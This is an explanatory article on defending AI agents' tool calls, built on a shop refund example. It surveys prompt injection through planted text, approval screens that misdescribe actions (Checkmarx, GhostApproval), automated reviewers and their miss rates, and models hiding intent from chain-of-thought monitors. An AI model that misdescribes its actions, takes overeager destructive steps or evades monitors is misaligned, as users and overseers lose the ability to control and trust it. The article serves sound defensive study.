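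According to the post, `title` is less of a concern because the worst result is a bad display name. That may understate the risk if a client shows the title to tired reviewers in an approval prompt.

An annotation also can't enforce anything, so a server can mark a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The post therefore advises developers to rely on sandboxes, network controls and other fixed rules for guarantees. It also suggests asking whether each new annotation is a hint, which is still useful if some servers get it wrong, or a contract, which has to be true and so must be enforced by software.

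The same question applies to the fields in the refund call. A reported confidence of 0.96 can help staff decide which cases to look at first. But the shop's gate treated it as a guarantee, since the payment was safe only if the number was right.

Later versions of the standard may give clients more information. At the time of the post, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one on trust and sensitivity by authors from GitHub and OpenAI. A new working group also planned to discuss whether tools should annotate their results as well as their definitions. A carrier's tool could then mark which parts of a delivery record came from its own scanners and which from a customer's note, though the shop would still have to decide whether to trust the carrier.

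### The refund call, field by field

The table labels the arguments of the kettle refund and the other values the harness could look up. "Trusted" means neither the customer nor the model could have written or changed the value.

| Value | Who supplied it | Label | What the harness can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `order_id`: K-1187 | Model | Untrusted | Whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer |
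| `amount`: 60 | Model | Untrusted | Whether it is within the order total and the policy limit |
| `confidence`: 0.96 | Model | Untrusted | Only that the number is in range |
| `reason`: "Item arrived damaged" | Model | Untrusted | Nothing, because no record shows the kettle's condition |
| Complaint about a late delivery | Customer | Untrusted | Which account sent it, and whether the delivery was late |
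| Customer's account | Harness, from the login | Trusted | |
| Order total: $60 | Harness, from the order record | Trusted | |
| Recipient: the card that paid | Harness, from the payment record | Trusted | |
| Delay: two days | Harness, from the carrier's dates | As trusted as the carrier | |
| Limit for late delivery: $5 | Harness, from the policy file | Trusted if only staff can edit the file | |
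| List of texts the model had read | Harness, from its own log | Trusted as a list, whatever the texts contain | |

The harness also has to avoid relying on unchecked values from the model when it looks things up. If it takes the order number from the model's call, planted text could lead the model to give the number of a more expensive order, and the harness would fetch a correct total for the wrong purchase. The shop can instead take the order number from the page where the customer opened the chat, or check that the order belongs to the account. The Model Context Protocol specification gives similar advice about identifiers that a model carries from one call to the next. The server should treat such an identifier only as a name and check on every call that the caller may use it.

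The recipient is safe for the simpler reason that the `refund` function has no argument for it, so the model can't choose who gets the money. If a developer added a `pay_to` argument for customers whose cards have expired, the recipient would become a model-authored field. Girrens and Wang illustrate the risk with an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The agent makes the payment the user asked for, with every step in the right order, but the money goes to the attacker.

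For a late delivery, the harness can now decide the refund without the model's confidence or reason. The carrier's dates confirm the delay, the policy allows $5, and the call is for $60, so the harness can reject the call or reduce the amount. For a damaged kettle, the trusted values only guarantee that the shop pays no more than $60 and that the money goes to the card used to buy the kettle. Staff still have to decide whether the kettle was damaged, and they should see "Item arrived damaged" as the model's claim, not as a finding by the shop.

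## Can an approval screen show what will really happen?

Suppose the shop sends every refund to staff for approval, and the approval screen reads "Refund $5 for late delivery". If the model wrote that sentence, the amount in the tool call could still be $60. An employee who clicked "Approve" would then think they had approved a $5 refund, but the harness would issue one for $60.

To close this gap, the shop needs an approval screen built from the call itself and a guarantee that the call shown is the call that runs. Designers of digital signatures and payment devices worked on both problems long before AI agents existed.

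### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature covers a sequence of bytes, but the signer sees only how those bytes are displayed on a screen. If an attacker can make the display differ from the bytes, the signer may agree to a contract they have never read. Security researchers call the requirement that the two match "what you see is what you sign". Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, notes that attacks on signed documents have repeatedly violated this requirement, and cites a 2002 paper on the problem.

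Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys for authorising payments, meet the requirement by having their own screen. A protected chip sends the payment details straight to that screen, so malicious software on the user's computer can't alter them on the way. This is a trusted path, a connection between a person and trusted software that other programs can't imitate or interfere with. The path has to protect the user's answer as well as the display, because software that can press the approve button could authorise a payment without changing the screen.

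European payment rules from 2018 also tie the approval to a specific payment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the code authorising a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either must invalidate the code.

A passkey, a login credential that a phone can hold, provides only part of this protection. The phone can sign a value that identifies one payment, but it doesn't display what it signs, so the user still depends on the web page that requests the signature to show the payment accurately.

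### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng calls the equivalent property for agents "Consent Integrity". In the table, A is an action with consequences, such as making a payment or deleting a file, and R(A) is what the screen shows about it.

| Condition | Requirement | At the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful rendering | Trusted software computes R(A) from A and ignores the agent's description | The screen takes the $60 from the call |
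| Faithfulness | R(A) includes every fact about A that matters for security, even if the agent disguised it | The screen shows the amount and who receives it |
| Trusted path | The agent can't draw on the screen, cover it or answer the prompt | Staff approve on a page the agent can't reach |
| Binding to execution | No other action can run under the approval for A | Approval of $5 can't release $60 |

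In 2025, the security company Checkmarx showed that a coding agent under attack could describe a harmful command as harmless on its approval screen. According to Weng, the agent makers who received the report considered this outside their threat models, meaning the attacks they design their products to withstand. Displaying the command itself doesn't fully solve the problem, because harmless text can push the dangerous part out of view and encoding can make it unreadable.

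Weng argues that agents are harder to protect than wallets, where a trusted chip controls the screen and the untrusted computer only proposes a payment. In an agent, the component that writes the description is the one under attack, so a separate program, called a mediator, has to observe the action and draw the screen.

The other difficulty is working out what the action means. A person can understand a payment with little help, because it has an amount and a recipient. The shop's refund is fairly similar to the wallet's payment, because each argument of the `refund` function has a fixed meaning. Actions are much harder to interpret when a tool accepts any command. For example, a coding agent's command may start a script that then downloads and runs more code.

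No analyser can correctly classify every command, so Weng defines a weaker form of the property relative to a given analyser, D. The screen must show every relevant fact that D can reliably extract, and anything D can't classify must appear as uninspectable or high-risk. The other three conditions don't change. The goal is to eliminate silent approval bypasses, in which a dangerous action runs although the screen neither showed the danger nor marked the action as uninspectable or high-risk.

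This form is achievable in principle because the software can label an action's effects as unknown. But the user then has to decide whether to approve the action without knowing what it will do.

### What the prototype flagged

Weng's prototype consists of about 500 lines of Python. For each command, it works roughly as follows:

1. It removes padding and decodes the forms of encoding it recognises.
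2. If the command runs a local script, it reads the script too.
3. It looks for dangers such as sending data over the network, reading passwords or keys, destroying data, gaining higher privileges, and writing outside the project.
4. If it finds a danger, it asks the user and names the danger. If it can't classify the command, it asks the user and marks the command uninspectable.
5. If the command uses a tool on a trust list and the analysis finds no danger, it lets the command run without asking.

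Weng tested it on two public collections written by other people. GTFOBins catalogues ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The tldr-pages collection has 28,798 examples of normal use, covering 6,503 tools. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and rates Weng reports.

| Result | Abuse commands | Ordinary commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
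| Prompt that names a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

Weng's main result is that the prototype flagged 90.0 percent of the abuse commands and passed the rest without a prompt. However, about two thirds of the flagged commands were marked only as uninspectable. The prototype also prompted for 95.9 percent of the ordinary commands, a slightly higher share than for the abuse commands, so a prompt by itself gave a user no reason to suspect an attack. Prompts that named a danger were more informative, since they were over three times as common among the abuse commands as among the ordinary ones.

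The 133 silent passes varied in seriousness. In 85 of them, the command wrote to a temporary directory that the analyser didn't count as outside the project. Another 19 commands wrote files inside the project that could do harm only when something used them later, and eight were harmless steps such as creating a directory. Weng treats the remaining 21, or 1.6 percent of all the abuse commands, as genuine gaps in the analysis.

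The prototype silently passed none of a small set of 22 attacks. It identified the danger in 17 and marked the other five uninspectable. But Weng wrote both the attacks and the analyser, and advises readers to trust the GTFOBins figure instead. An earlier version also had no silent passes on Weng's own examples, yet it missed common abuses of trusted tools.

### Why one trust list drives both numbers

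All the silent passes used tools on the trust list. In 83.4 percent of the ordinary commands, the only reason for the uninspectable mark was that the tool wasn't on the list.

If Weng removed a tool from the list, every use of it would bring up a prompt, whether harmful or harmless. With an empty list, the user would have to approve nearly everything and would probably develop approval fatigue. Adding a tool stops its harmless uses from interrupting the user, but it also allows any abuses that the analyser fails to recognise to run without a prompt.

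A better analyser can reduce silent passes without shortening the list. Weng added a check for writes outside the project, checked more tools for password and key access, and made the analyser read commands nested inside other commands. Silent passes fell from 15.0 to 10.0 percent. Weng argues that inspecting commands only before they run can improve the trade-off but not eliminate it, and suggests watching what programs do as they run.

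The 87.0 percent probably overstates how often an agent's user would see the uninspectable mark. The tldr-pages collection includes examples for obscure tools alongside those for tools that developers use all day. If an agent mostly runs common tools, more of the tools it runs would be on the list. The 10.0 percent doesn't measure the risk in a normal session either, since every command in GTFOBins is an abuse.

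*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents often either asked the user for approval many times or left the decision to an AI reviewer that the user could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance. None of the 21 proposed systems combined formally defined rules and predictable enforcement with little work for the user.

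Weng's results cover only part of Consent Integrity. The prototype analyses commands, draws the screen content and refuses any command that differs from the approved one. It does not force every action to go through the mediator, and it has no trusted path. Weng specifies both but assumes them in the tests. Weng, the paper's only author, used a stand-in instead of live commercial agents. The tests also involved no people, so they don't show whether users would understand a truthful screen or keep reading it after many prompts.

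### Binding an approval to one exact call

To bind an approval to a call, software can use a hash, a short value computed from data that changes if any part of the data changes. It first puts the call into a standard form, so that the order of the fields doesn't matter, and then computes

h = H(standard form of the call)

where H is the hash function. The approval applies only to h. If anyone changes the refund from $5 to $60 after an employee approves it, the new call has a different hash and the harness refuses it. Weng's prototype refused all three swapped actions in this way, though that would not help if the agent could act without going through the mediator.

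Kodathala and colleagues built a fuller system, ASU, which makes the approval in four steps:

1. A gateway on a separate computer receives the agent's call and stores it in standard form.
2. The gateway shows the user a card on their phone, drawn from the stored call. The agent's own explanation appears in a closed box marked untrusted.
3. The user approves with a passkey, which signs a value that includes the call's hash.
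4. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway rejects them.

In scripted tests, four kinds of attack that act after the user's approval succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole run or session. None succeeded against ASU. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten existing agent frameworks and similar systems, and could measure whether the approved action stayed fixed in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept it fixed, one did so partly, and four let another party or program change it after approval.

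Binding doesn't help if the approval screen is misleading. Kodathala and colleagues therefore also tested 609 cases from AgentDojo in which the agent requested an attacker's action but described the user's own task. They used programs as approvers. An approver that compared the screen with the task let 54 percent of the attacks through when the screen showed the agent's description, but 3 percent when it showed ASU's card. The user's policy allowed the actions in that 3 percent without a prompt.

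An approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was shown did no better with ASU's card, because the card still included the explanation. Attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time with either screen, but only 5 percent of the time when the researchers removed the explanation. They had no data on people, and an approver that compares every detail is more careful than any person, so these figures show the range of possible effects, not how well staff would do.

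Fifteen current language models, acting as approvers, refused 30 percent of a separate set of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98 percent when they saw the card. They refused 16 percent of harmless requests with the card and none with the description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of the refusals of harmless requests, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2 percent.

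The phone itself made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own computer, except where ASU offered to approve similar calls in advance. But none of the attacks tampered with the computer's display, which is the main danger a separate device protects against. ASU also assumes that the page on the phone accurately shows the call that the passkey is about to approve, so, like Weng's work, it doesn't test the trusted path.

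### GhostApproval

In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that six coding assistants could write to a file outside a project while appearing to edit one inside it. A file name in a project can be a link to another location on the computer. Several assistants showed the user the link's name but not its target. When Wiz tested Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the real target, but the approval prompt showed only the project file.

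Binding the approval to the call would not have solved this, because the file name in the call could stay the same from approval to execution. The screen lacked what Weng calls faithfulness, because it did not show that the write would go outside the project. If the tool runs on the gateway's computer, ASU resolves such links before it draws the card.

Some assistants failed in ways unrelated to what the approval screen displayed. Two wrote the file before the user could decide, and one didn't ask for confirmation. The table gives each maker's response as Wiz reported it.

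| Assistant | What the user saw | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo option after the write | Fixed in May 2026 |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the project file's name | Report rejected, though current versions give a warning |
| Augment | No prompt | Report acknowledged, no fix by publication |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the project file's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
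| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the project file's name | Fixed in May 2026 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the write | Report acknowledged, no fix by publication |

Anthropic told Wiz that the case fell outside its threat model. A user who starts Claude Code in a directory must first confirm that they trust the directory, and this user had also approved the edit. Wiz calls this position coherent but argues that consent requires accurate information, and that the prompt did not provide it.

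Anthropic has a point that a coding agent can't fully protect someone who trusts a malicious project. But a user can trust a directory without knowing that a particular edit will land outside it. If trusting the directory meant approving every later edit, Claude Code would have no reason to ask about individual edits.

The two companies disagree less about what the screen should show. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 resolve these links and warn before writing to sensitive files. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that, after an internal review, it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, in its table of affected products and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

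Google, one of the six makers, owns Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*. Wiz's comparison of the makers' responses therefore calls for some caution, but Amazon and Cursor also treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it.

### Effects that one action doesn't show

Even without an attacker, an approved command can do more than its text shows. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code permission to run one exact command that saves changes to a project's history. The project had a setting that automatically included every changed file. In 9 of 20 runs, the command also saved an edit to a notes file not named in the command's text.

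Wang's defence bound each approval to details such as the agent, session, tool and permitted command. In a replay of the recorded runs, it would have stopped only one of the nine, where the model had added a second command. In the other eight, the agent ran exactly what the user had approved, and the extra effect came from the project's settings.

Wang designed these projects to produce such effects, so the rates don't show how common the effects are elsewhere. Whether the effects count as failures also depends on what the user meant to approve, since a developer who chose that setting might expect the notes to be included. In 2 of 20 runs of a separate test, the model's description of a command left out the file the command touched. Wang checked this by searching for the file's name and didn't ask people whether the description misled them.

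Several actions that each look harmless can also add up to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The approval screen correctly shows the file and recipient, but the user had forbidden sending the full data.

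Their system catches this with provenance labels. The approval screen shows the user's original restriction and shows that the report contains full invoice data. In a study with 80 volunteers, people approved 55.0 percent of unsafe requests when they saw a short description, 43.3 percent when they saw the exact arguments, and 24.2 percent when they saw the linked history. When they saw the same facts in a plain log, they approved 32.5 percent, but the study was too small to establish that linking the facts was better than listing them.

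The volunteers saw correct statements, but a real system would have to produce them itself. In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitoring software identified 107, reported insufficient evidence for six, and missed seven.

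## Should an automated reviewer read the agent's reasons?

Staff who check refunds all day get tired, so the shop might give the job to a second model. The developer has to decide what this reviewer reads. The first model's reason might explain a refund that looks odd, or it might lead the reviewer to approve a bad one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built automated reviewers for their coding agents. Anthropic never shows its classifier the agent's reasons, while OpenAI shows its reviewer some of them.

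### What auto mode's classifier sees

Claude Code used to ask users for approval by default. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier takes over most approvals. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

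The agent can read and search files without review by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because users can check those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

For each of these actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own messages, the descriptions attached to tool calls, and all tool results, so only the executable part of each call remains. The classifier then works in two stages:

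1. A fast stage answers yes or no to blocking the action. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
2. If the answer is yes, a slower stage reads the same input again and reasons before it decides.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the classifier's reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

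### Why Anthropic leaves the reasons out

Anthropic worries that an agent could persuade a classifier by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly approved a deletion or that the files were definitely its own. It therefore wants the classifier to judge the agent's actions rather than its explanations. An overeager agent can produce such justifications even when no attacker is involved.

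Tool results are a separate problem because they are the main route by which an attacker's text reaches the agent. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to comply. The classifier never reads the file, only the agent's command to send passwords to an address the user didn't mention, which should be enough reason to block it.

If the classifier reads the agent's prose, an attacker's argument can reach it even when tool results are removed. The model can copy a justification, such as "Item arrived damaged", from planted text into its own explanation.

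Anthropic also tested other inputs:

| What the classifier reads | Result |
| --- | --- |
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and tool results | Less accurate on overeager actions |
| Tool calls only | Missed the fewest dangerous actions, but blocked some that users had plainly asked for |

Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. But it gives no figures for the rejected versions, and it added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so either could have caused the drop in accuracy. The argument for removing reasons is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

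### What the classifier can't check

If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent got the ID from a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out tool results protects better against prompt injection.

Its internal incident log includes a similar case. A user asked Claude to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, though it might have belonged to someone else. Auto mode is meant to block such a call because the user hadn't identified the job. But a correct job number from a reliable query would look the same to the classifier. The harness could help by adding a provenance label that marks the number as coming from the job list, without showing the classifier the rest of the query result.

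The classifier looks for permission in the user's messages, so who writes those messages strongly affects its verdicts. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much agent defences leave open, used the system prompt to tell Claude Code's agent which calls to propose, and recorded auto mode's verdicts. When it put the same instructions in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call.

That is reasonable for a coding agent, which works for its user. But at the shop, the user is the customer, and the planted text is in the customer's message. A reviewer designed like auto mode's classifier would see a request for a full refund and a call that pays one. The shop would have to tell its reviewer that permission comes from the refund policy and that the customer's message is only a claim.

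The same difficulty arises when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its task as a user message, so whatever the first agent asked for looks authorised. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks the task before the handover, while the original user's messages are still available. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back, in case planted text hijacked that agent during the task.

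### Accuracy in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions when it published the design. The first set was real tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was real overeager actions that an employee had either refused or later flagged. The third was synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Real calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
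| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage reduced the number of wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40, but it also released dangerous actions that the fast stage had caught. The fast stage had flagged 39 of the 57 leaks that got through.

The 17 percent figure represents about nine missed actions. With only 52 cases, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent, so the real rate could be about half that or nearly twice as high. The fast stage's 6.6 percent doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Repeated runs would reduce the noise from the model but wouldn't make the 52 actions more representative.

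In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by changing the prompt, but each change did more harm than good. So a classifier's own reasoning can lead it to wrongly approve an action, even when it never reads the agent's arguments.

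The three sets don't measure how well the classifier resists an attacker. A hijacked agent might attempt leaks like the synthetic ones, but Anthropic didn't produce the synthetic leaks by planting text for an agent to read.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The miss rate was much higher in an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In one, a user wants to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812, but the system also holds similarly named jobs that the agent must leave alone. Fixed rules determined which items each request covered. Claude Opus then judged every action that changed something, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

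| | All actions | Actions the classifier reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised actions allowed | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
| Authorised actions blocked | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The 95 percent interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8 to 87.4 percent. The difference between the columns comes from 93 file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual command for a task was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects instead. Of those edits, 51 were unauthorised.

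Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases arose in normal work. They also used only one agent model, Sonnet 4.6, on simulated systems, and ran each request once. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The results show how auto mode handled hard cases in April 2026, but they don't measure how often it fails in everyday use.

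Still, the errors may partly reflect what information the classifier was given. It seemed better at stopping commands with many targets than commands that named one wrong target, though part of this difference came from the mix of tasks. In the job tasks, it allowed 15 of the 30 unauthorised actions it reviewed, although Anthropic lists "cancel my job" among the cases auto mode should block. To decide whether a job belonged to the user, the classifier would have needed facts about the system that were in the tool results. The agent's reason might not have helped, since an agent that has picked the wrong job will probably describe it as the right one.

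### Seventy-two injection scenarios

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection against Claude Code and Codex in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so each model faced 720 attempts. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with it |
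| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic presents the zeros as evidence that auto mode reduces the risk of injection. But if the average of 0.09 percent covers the same three models, only about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Auto mode's scan for planted instructions was also running, so the test couldn't show which of the two defences caused the drop to zero.

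The Codex result is more informative about the value of a reviewer, because successful attacks fell from 137 to 42. It doesn't show which parts of the reviewer's input mattered. It also isn't a comparison of the two reviewers, because the underlying models differed so much even without a reviewer.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not either reviewer. It also replaced both companies' browser tools with its own, which lacked the originals' safeguards. Anthropic says the results therefore reflect the underlying models more than a complete product, and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

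### What Codex's reviewer sees

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's automated reviewer usually reads the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action that needs approval. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning.

The documentation doesn't mention the `justification` field, but Codex's public source code shows how the reviewer receives it. In a March 2026 change, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, the harness prepares a record of each shell command for the reviewer, with the command, the folder, the permissions it needs and the agent's justification if there is one. The same change stopped the harness from repeating the justification elsewhere in the reviewer's input as background for a retry. So in that version the reviewer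 read the agent's reason only as a labelled field of the request.

| Input | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The proposed action | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Reason or description attached to the call | No | Yes, in the March 2026 code |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
| Hidden reasoning | No | No |

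A later correction to the code shows why OpenAI keeps the tool results. Codex used to replace the whole transcript with a short placeholder if the user's messages alone exceeded the size limit. Lin explains in *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget* that the reviewer could then lose the recent tool call and result that showed what it was reviewing. This was a particular problem for network requests, because a reviewer can't judge much from their records, which in the March code contain little more than an address, a protocol and a port.

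*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of an automated reviewer. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests that users had approved. It denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 percent of synthetic injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The injection figure drops to 90.2 percent when other categories, such as deletion and tampering, are included, though the researchers often agreed that the cases the reviewer let through weren't serious.

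These rates look better than Anthropic's, but each company chose its own cases, and OpenAI's dangerous cases were synthetic. The reviewers also have different jobs. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer checked only the other 720 and denied seven.

OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether the misleading text was in the justification, the agent's updates or a tool result. They also don't compare the reviewer's accuracy with and without the justification, so neither company has published a measurement of how the agent's reasons affect a reviewer.

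### Facts in place of reasons

A reviewer that needs more context can get it from the environment instead of the agent. Anthropic improved its classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It mainly added information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and the state of its files. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

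The classifier now also receives fields showing where the agent is about to publish code and whether a command could discard unsaved work. The system controls these fields, so the agent can't alter them. They also partly make up for leaving out tool results.

The reviewer can learn more if the harness tries the command first. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the reviewer a short report of its effects. If the reviewer blocks the command, the system restores the earlier state.

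The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command, so a reviewer could not tell them apart from the text. The table shows the same reviewer model's results, in percent, with different inputs.

| What the reviewer read | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
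| Command only | 44.1 | 52.0 |
| Full dialogue | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8 | 1.0 |

When the reviewer wasn't given a command's effects, adding the dialogue made it block more commands of every kind. When it was given the effects, adding the dialogue brought no benefit, and harm occurred in eight tasks instead of one. This difference could be chance, since each task ran only once. The dialogue also contains much more than the agent's reasons. Still, these results give little support to the idea that a reviewer needs the agent's reasons when it already has the command's effects.

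Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode, and 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced its classifier with their own system, the rate fell to 6.9 percent. Both systems used an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a GLM model as the agent, so these figures reflect auto mode's inputs and rules more than the product Anthropic sells.

Trial runs have limits too. An attacker could write a tool that behaves well until it detects that it has left the sandbox, and the tests didn't include such attackers. Some actions, such as sending a message or a payment, can't be tried because the harness can't undo them. The shop can't make a trial payment of $60, but its harness can show the reviewer the order total, the length of the delay and the $5 limit.

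### The case for reading written reasoning

Some bad actions look normal whatever facts the reviewer has. A $60 refund for a damaged kettle resembles many honest ones, and no record shows the kettle's condition. The model's reasoning, however, might show that the customer complained only about a delay and that the message contained a note requesting the full amount. In the turns that Dong and colleagues sampled, the reasoning often identified a risk that the agent didn't deal with. A classifier that never reads the reasoning can't use these warnings.

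Anthropic calls its classifier and the monitoring of written reasoning complementary. The classifier can block a harmful action even if the model hides its intentions, while a monitor can detect harmful reasoning behind an action that looks innocent. Trębacz and colleagues also recommend using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside Auto-review. They warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intent, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

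The two companies therefore disagree less than their designs suggest. Both keep hidden reasoning from the reviewer that approves actions, and both see a use for a separate monitor that reads it. They differ over whether the reviewer should see the text the agent writes for others. That text is probably less revealing than the hidden reasoning, since models in the hint experiments mentioned the hint far less often in their answers than in their thinking. A justification may help the reviewer understand an unusual but legitimate request. However, it also gives an attacker a way to address the reviewer, and it will often leave out the planted text.

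Monitoring a model's reasoning also works only while that reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model does. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. That weakens the case for relying on reasoning and makes checks on the agent's actions more important.

A developer can also limit the effect of persuasive reasoning by letting the monitor that reads it hold actions for review but never approve them. Planted text can then at most stop the monitor from holding an action. It can't overturn a block by the reviewer that judges the action. This design causes more false alarms, because models sometimes discuss risks even when their decisions are good.

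The shop could let its reviewer decide from the call, the order record and the refund policy, while a separate monitor reads the model's thinking and stated reason and can only refer a refund to staff for review. If the model tried to refund $60 for a late delivery, the reviewer would refuse however convincing the reason was. If the model claimed the kettle was damaged, the records couldn't show whether that was true, and the monitor might be the only automated check that could notice the planted text.

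## How well do people judge the actions they are asked to approve?

When the gate or the monitor holds a refund, a member of staff reads it and decides whether to approve it. Whether this review helps depends on how often people notice a bad action among many ordinary ones. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command, and 86 percent of them approved it.

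### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Each tester worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through the session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm.

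The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

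A developer might have a person check whatever the classifier allows. These testers would have caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, raising the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and a few hard ones could account for the difference.

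Letting people overrule the classifier may make things worse. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, and all 800 would have been allowed if those approvals had counted. That is a worst case, because someone who is told that a command failed a safety check will probably examine it more carefully than someone who sees another routine prompt.

These figures cover only dangerous commands, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100 percent without getting any work done. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected or the classifier blocked in this experiment.

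### Fatigue, and what the experiment leaves open

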